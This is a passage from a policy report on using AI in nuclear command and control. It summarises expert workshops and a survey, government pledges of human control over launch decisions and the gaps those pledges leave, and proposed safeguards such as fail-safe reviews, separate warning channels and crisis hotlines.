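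Reactor operation and weapons handling also call for different responses to uncertainty. Operators can usually shut a reactor down and investigate, although its fuel still needs cooling. At an air base, stopping a routine weapons move does little harm, so software can safely block it whenever the records conflict. During a war, the same block could stop a crew from carrying out a valid order. The strictest automated checks therefore belong in peacetime storage, transport and training.

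Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that an AI could mix bad advice with good to keep reactor operators alert. Weapons units could do something similar more safely. An inspector could put the wrong pylon of dummy missiles on the schedule, let the tracking software approve it, and see which crew stops the move.

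## Expert judgement, official commitments and proposed safeguards

An air base can try out a new checking tool on dummy missiles, but nobody can run a similar trial of a president's decision during a nuclear attack. Much of the policy debate therefore relies on expert judgement. Since 2023, six projects have collected it in a structured way:

- McDonnell and colleagues worked at CNA, a non-profit research organisation. They listed ways in which the United States, Russia and China might use AI in their nuclear forces around 2035. They then discussed the lists at two day-long workshops with specialists from government, universities and think tanks.
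- Saltini's 2023 study covered the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Saltini's organisation, the European Leadership Network, commissioned reviews of the British, Chinese, French and Russian debates and held two workshops, the second with experts from all five countries.
- In December 2024, a two-day meeting of strategic experts in Geneva considered the same five countries. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) summarises the discussion and warns that the participants did not agree on everything in it.
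- The Federation of American Scientists held a one-day workshop in February 2025 for 30 people from Congress, the executive branch, universities, think tanks and funding bodies.
- The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* contains the materials for an exercise in April 2025. More than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society discussed four imagined futures.
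- Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts between April and July. A section on nuclear weapons was optional, and 42 people answered it.

### How independent the experts are

Two funders supported five of the six projects. The State Department's arms control bureau paid for the CNA study and supported the European one. The Future of Life Institute supported the Geneva meeting, the February workshop and the survey. In 2025 it also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A funder's views can affect whom organisers invite and which questions they ask, though they don't make a finding wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the exercise and the survey, says its supporters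 do not determine its conclusions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 survey invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. Everyone in the sample was based in the United States.

Secrecy limits all six projects. Officials who know how NC3 works today cannot describe it at an unclassified workshop, and the April exercise used invented scenarios partly for this reason. People at the February workshop knew of no US process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, though classified guidance might exist.

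### Where the experts agree

Hardly anyone in these projects wants a machine to decide on nuclear use. In the survey, 96% of respondents said that a human must make any such decision, and 89% said that AI should not control NC3 autonomously. Saltini found the same view among officials or experts in all five countries. This agreement resolves little of the debate, because few people besides Lowther and McGiffin have publicly proposed an alternative, and most of the uses under discussion are in warning, analysis and advice.

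Experts broadly prefer to use AI in nuclear operations for narrow tasks that people can check. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that AI was most useful where the stakes were low, success was easy to measure, real data existed and a person could oversee the result. Survey respondents trusted current AI with some protective functions in nuclear command, control and communications, but hardly at all with command authority. Several distinguished programs whose reasoning they could trace from language models. One wrote that with a language model "you have to check EVERYTHING", which a crew could not do in the few minutes after a missile warning.

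Of the 42 nuclear respondents, 21 (50%) were concerned about adding current and near-term AI to NC3, 12 (29%) were neutral or had mixed views, and nine (21%) were positive. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of concerned experts could have been from about 35% to 65%. The question also covered NC3 as a whole, so someone who liked AI for network defence but feared it in missile warning had to give a single answer.

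The respondents worried more about mistakes than about sabotage. When they chose their top three risks from a list, 62% included erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

The experts mostly hoped AI would help outside the warning system. Asked for AI's best possible effect on nuclear risk, survey respondents pointed to checking compliance with arms-control agreements. The Geneva experts thought AI could help detect nuclear tests. Both uses give people days or weeks to examine the evidence.

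### Where they split

Participants in the February workshop put early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, whereas the survey respondents ranked faulty warnings among the worst dangers. Much of this difference comes from the kind of AI each group had in mind. The workshop participants were describing older, rule-based software that combines data from several sources, and they became more worried when the discussion turned to generative AI.

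The Geneva Centre for Security Policy reports a much stricter view, that neural networks (the layered programs behind language models and most modern image recognition) are too unpredictable for any military system. Saltini proposed a narrower moratorium on high-risk models in NC3, based on a scoring system for each model's risks. No nuclear-armed state appears to have announced either restriction. The United States may already be unable to meet the stricter standard, because the developer of the FORGE warning software says the software contains machine learning throughout. Some Russian analysts consider radar processing a good use of AI because a malfunction there would do comparatively little harm.

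The experts also disagree about decision time. McDonnell and colleagues list it both as a benefit of AI and as a danger. On the positive side, they think AI could save time at several points:

- *Before an attack*, it could spot preparations sooner. In October 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American spy plane photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and senior officials learning what the pictures showed. Analysts had to receive, develop and interpret the film first.
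- *During the briefing*, it could produce options and compare their risks faster than staff can.
- *After the decision*, it could speed up sending the launch order and checking that it is genuine, which would let the president decide later.

The first of these is the most promising, because it could save hours or days instead of seconds. The last is the most doubtful. Crews check orders because a false one could start a war, so a faster check is an improvement only if it is just as reliable.

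The danger is that each rival will use AI to act faster than the others, leaving all of them with less time. Participants in the February workshop added that instant analysis might itself encourage leaders to decide sooner. McDonnell and colleagues could not say whether AI would raise or lower nuclear risk overall, because that depends on what each country builds and how well it works.

They also suggest deliberately biasing an AI adviser towards restraint. In their account of the Cuban Missile Crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended actions that would have led to nuclear war, and the main exceptions were Adlai Stevenson and, to a lesser extent, George Ball. A program could make the case for restraint if nobody in the room did. Leaders who knew that it always argued for restraint would learn little from its recommendation, but it could still help by suggesting a way out that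 nobody had considered.

The April exercise explored how international rules might change these effects. Its four futures combined different amounts of AI in NC3 with strong or weak international norms:

| | Strong international norms | Weak international norms |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive use of AI | AI improves warning and reduces false alarms, while humans keep launch authority | Rivals race to add AI, and leaders have less time to decide |
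| Limited or uneven use of AI | States reserve AI for support work such as maintenance | Some states hold back while others rush in and suffer false alarms |

The organisers wrote these outcomes into the scenarios and asked participants not to "fight the scenario", so the exercise can help people find problems and remedies, but it is not evidence that norms would have these effects. It seems realistic that, even in the most restrictive future, some analysts suspect AI has entered intelligence filtering and cyber defence without anyone fully considering the consequences for nuclear decisions.

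### What governments have promised

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise. Their joint paper for the 2020 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted in Saltini's 2025 brief, commits them to human oversight and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The first version of an American declaration on military AI, launched in February 2023, used similar language, as did the non-binding *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 international summit on responsible military AI.

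Saltini reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a significant step for China, which a year earlier had not officially said what role AI might play in its nuclear forces. But the statement is narrower than the three-country promise because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it.

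Russia had made no similar statement by early 2025, although Russian experts agreed that humans should and would make such decisions. The expert studies concentrate on the five recognised nuclear powers and barely cover India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. This gap is serious because survey respondents particularly feared that a weaker state might build an automated retaliation system that malfunctioned.

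In the United States, members of Congress introduced several bills after contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down in early 2026 over autonomous targeting and domestic surveillance. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin each proposed limits on military AI, and House members introduced a bipartisan bill on human authority over autonomous weapons. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Both chambers still have to pass the ban before it can become law.

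Meanwhile, the executive branch has pushed for faster adoption of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring advanced AI models to troops and intelligence analysts more quickly. The Pentagon had already written in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Both positions are compatible with a ban on automated launch. Under such a ban, an intelligence analyst can still use a language model every day, even if the analyst's reports influence a nuclear decision.

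### What a human in the loop leaves uncovered

The table compares the wording of three texts with the steps that lead to a launch.

| What AI might do | US-China statement, 2024 | British, French and US promise | Senate committee text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard or mark a satellite track | not covered | covered if "critical to informing" the decision | not covered |
| Estimate how likely an attack is | not covered | probably covered | not covered |
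| Suggest targets and responses | not covered | probably covered | not covered |
| Decide to launch | covered | covered | covered |
| Pass on the order | not mentioned | covered | covered only if AI could change or make the decision |

Suppose an AI assessment exaggerates the danger of a political crisis, so when an alarm comes, the president's advisers say it is 91% likely to be real. The correct figure is 9%, as in the earlier worked example. The president considers the options, reads out the code and orders a launch. This breaks neither the US-China statement nor the proposed American ban, because a human made the decision.

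The three-country promise is stronger because it covers information as well as decisions, but it calls only for human oversight and involvement. A crew member who accepts the software's rating of every track without examining any of them is still involved. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that governments had not agreed on what human control means in practice.

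The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that a promise of human control is important but insufficient. If leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or events move too fast for them to manage without AI, it is unclear how much control they have. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

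A useful commitment might, for example, require a person to examine the direct sensor data before a warning reaches the president, and require briefers to identify every conclusion that came from AI. Officials could then test in an exercise whether crews complied.

Rivals would still struggle to check each other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show what a neural network will do in a crisis, and a government could install different software after the inspectors left.

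States that cannot verify each other's promises may assume the worst. Participants in the February workshop feared that a government might believe its rival had connected early warning directly to launch, and act on that belief in a crisis. An unverifiable promise still has some value at home because it gives engineers a requirement to design for and officers a reason to reject a system that breaks it.

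### Safeguards that experts have proposed

Most of the proposals deal with the part of the process that the launch promises leave out.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Known adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Unnoticed ways for a fault to lead to nuclear use | Experts have urged all nuclear powers to hold them; no review focused on AI appears to be public |
| Independent testing | Developers' exaggerated or untested claims | Partial in the United States, for missile defence and for AI models in general |
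| A separate warning channel | One software fault that affects every sensor's data | American crews had direct sensor feeds in 1979 and 1980; current arrangements are largely secret |
| Protected deliberation time | Faster software leading to faster decisions | None known |
| Operator training | Too much or too little trust in AI | Crews train regularly; little is public about training with faulty AI |
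| Crisis hotlines | A rival mistaking a malfunction for an attack | Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963; none specifically for AI faults is known |
| Exchanges between rivals | Worst-case assumptions about the other side's AI | The 2024 US-China statement and unofficial expert meetings |

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check of nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to extend these reviews to AI. Earlier reviewers could usually assume that equipment worked as designed and could be fully tested, but neither assumption is safe for a machine-learning system. Reviewers would also need to understand both fields, since most AI developers know little about nuclear operations and many nuclear officials know little about advanced AI.

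The evidence for reviews comes more from past incidents than from measurement. An independent team could have noticed, before a chip failed in 1980, that the messages NORAD sent to test its communication lines looked like attack warnings. But reviews can miss bad habits. Twelve major inspections gave no clear sign of the lax procedures that let six warheads leave Minot in 2007. In a review of an AI system, reviewers would have to read the manuals, follow real data from the sensor to the president's briefing, and watch crews at work.

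About three-quarters of survey respondents rated testing as effective against catastrophic AI risks in general, more than for any other measure, but respondents also complained that the government could not assess AI without relying on the companies that sell it. The evidence supports their concern. The public figures for missile-warning software come mostly from developers, and the Pentagon's test office found large gaps in the testing of missile defence. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year set up a standard framework for assessing AI models, but a general assessment would not show how a model behaves inside a warning system. Even excellent testing cannot measure errors that might occur once in a century, so the other safeguards have to limit the harm when software fails.

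The most direct safeguard would be a separate warning channel. At least one satellite or radar feed would reach the crew through its own computer and display, without passing through the AI. If the main system reported an attack, the crew would look for it on the separate display. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 provide unusually good evidence for this safeguard, because checks of direct feeds showed within minutes that there was no attack.

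The Geneva Centre for Security Policy records a similar proposal, that leaders who use rule-based AI for advice should always have other sources to compare it with. A second AI product would be a weaker check if it shared software with the first or tended to make the same mistakes. The main drawback of a separate channel is the cost of maintaining older equipment and keeping crews practised in using it. The United States would have to plan for a separate channel now, because the Space Force intends to bring radar data into FORGE alongside the satellite data.

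Governments need a separate rule for how to use the time that software saves. A government could decide that when software confirms a warning two minutes earlier, the crew gets some of that time for checks and the president gets the rest for deliberation. Exercises would show whether this happened. Suppose the president used to receive the warning at minute 9 and decide at minute 17. If new software moves both two minutes earlier, to minutes 7 and 15, the president still has eight minutes to decide. If the decision stays at minute 17, the president has ten.

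No one appears to have tested such a rule in a nuclear exercise. The closest evidence comes from other fields. Luggage screeners were more accurate when they had more time, and commanders in the war with Iran seem to have used faster targeting to strike more targets. The rule would be easy to enforce on staff, who can follow a minimum checklist before they call the president, but much harder to enforce on a president. No rule can extend the time before an incoming missile lands. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments compare AI with changes in doctrine before adopting it. One such change, a delayed-response order, could give a president hours to decide.

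Training addresses mistakes that the software cannot prevent. McDonnell and colleagues distinguish how much an operator initially trusts the system from the skill of continually monitoring its performance, which fades without practice. The West Point cadets' results suggest, but do not prove, that preparation helps. The content of the training also matters, since the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the machine. Early-warning crews need exercises in which the AI is sometimes wrong and sometimes right when they expect it to be wrong, so that they learn to check its output instead of always accepting or rejecting it.

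Hotlines let one government explain an accident before another responds to it. The Geneva experts proposed a dedicated link for cases in which AI malfunctions or someone doubts its output. This would help most with ambiguous events, such as a drone that crosses a border by mistake. It would help less after a missile warning, because a country that had launched a real attack might also call to blame a computer. The message also has to reach the operators of the warning systems. Norway told Russia in advance about its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. AI can also imitate a leader's voice, so both sides need a way to prove who is calling.

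Rival governments could start with modest exchanges. Among the survey's nuclear respondents, 72% supported confidence-building measures for AI, such as sharing information about policies, and only 26% favoured relying on informal norms alone. The five recognised nuclear powers already share a glossary of nuclear terms, and the Geneva experts suggested adding AI to it. This would be worthwhile because Saltini found that all five accept the idea of a human in the loop but may mean different things by it. Saltini recommended official talks on keeping human control and unofficial meetings on how to do so technically.

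Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for a treaty on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. Confidence-building measures require less proof than a treaty, so they can begin sooner, but there is little direct evidence that they would prevent a mistaken launch. They also depend on rivals talking to each other. The United States and Russia lost one of their main reasons to talk in February 2026, when New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear warheads, expired.
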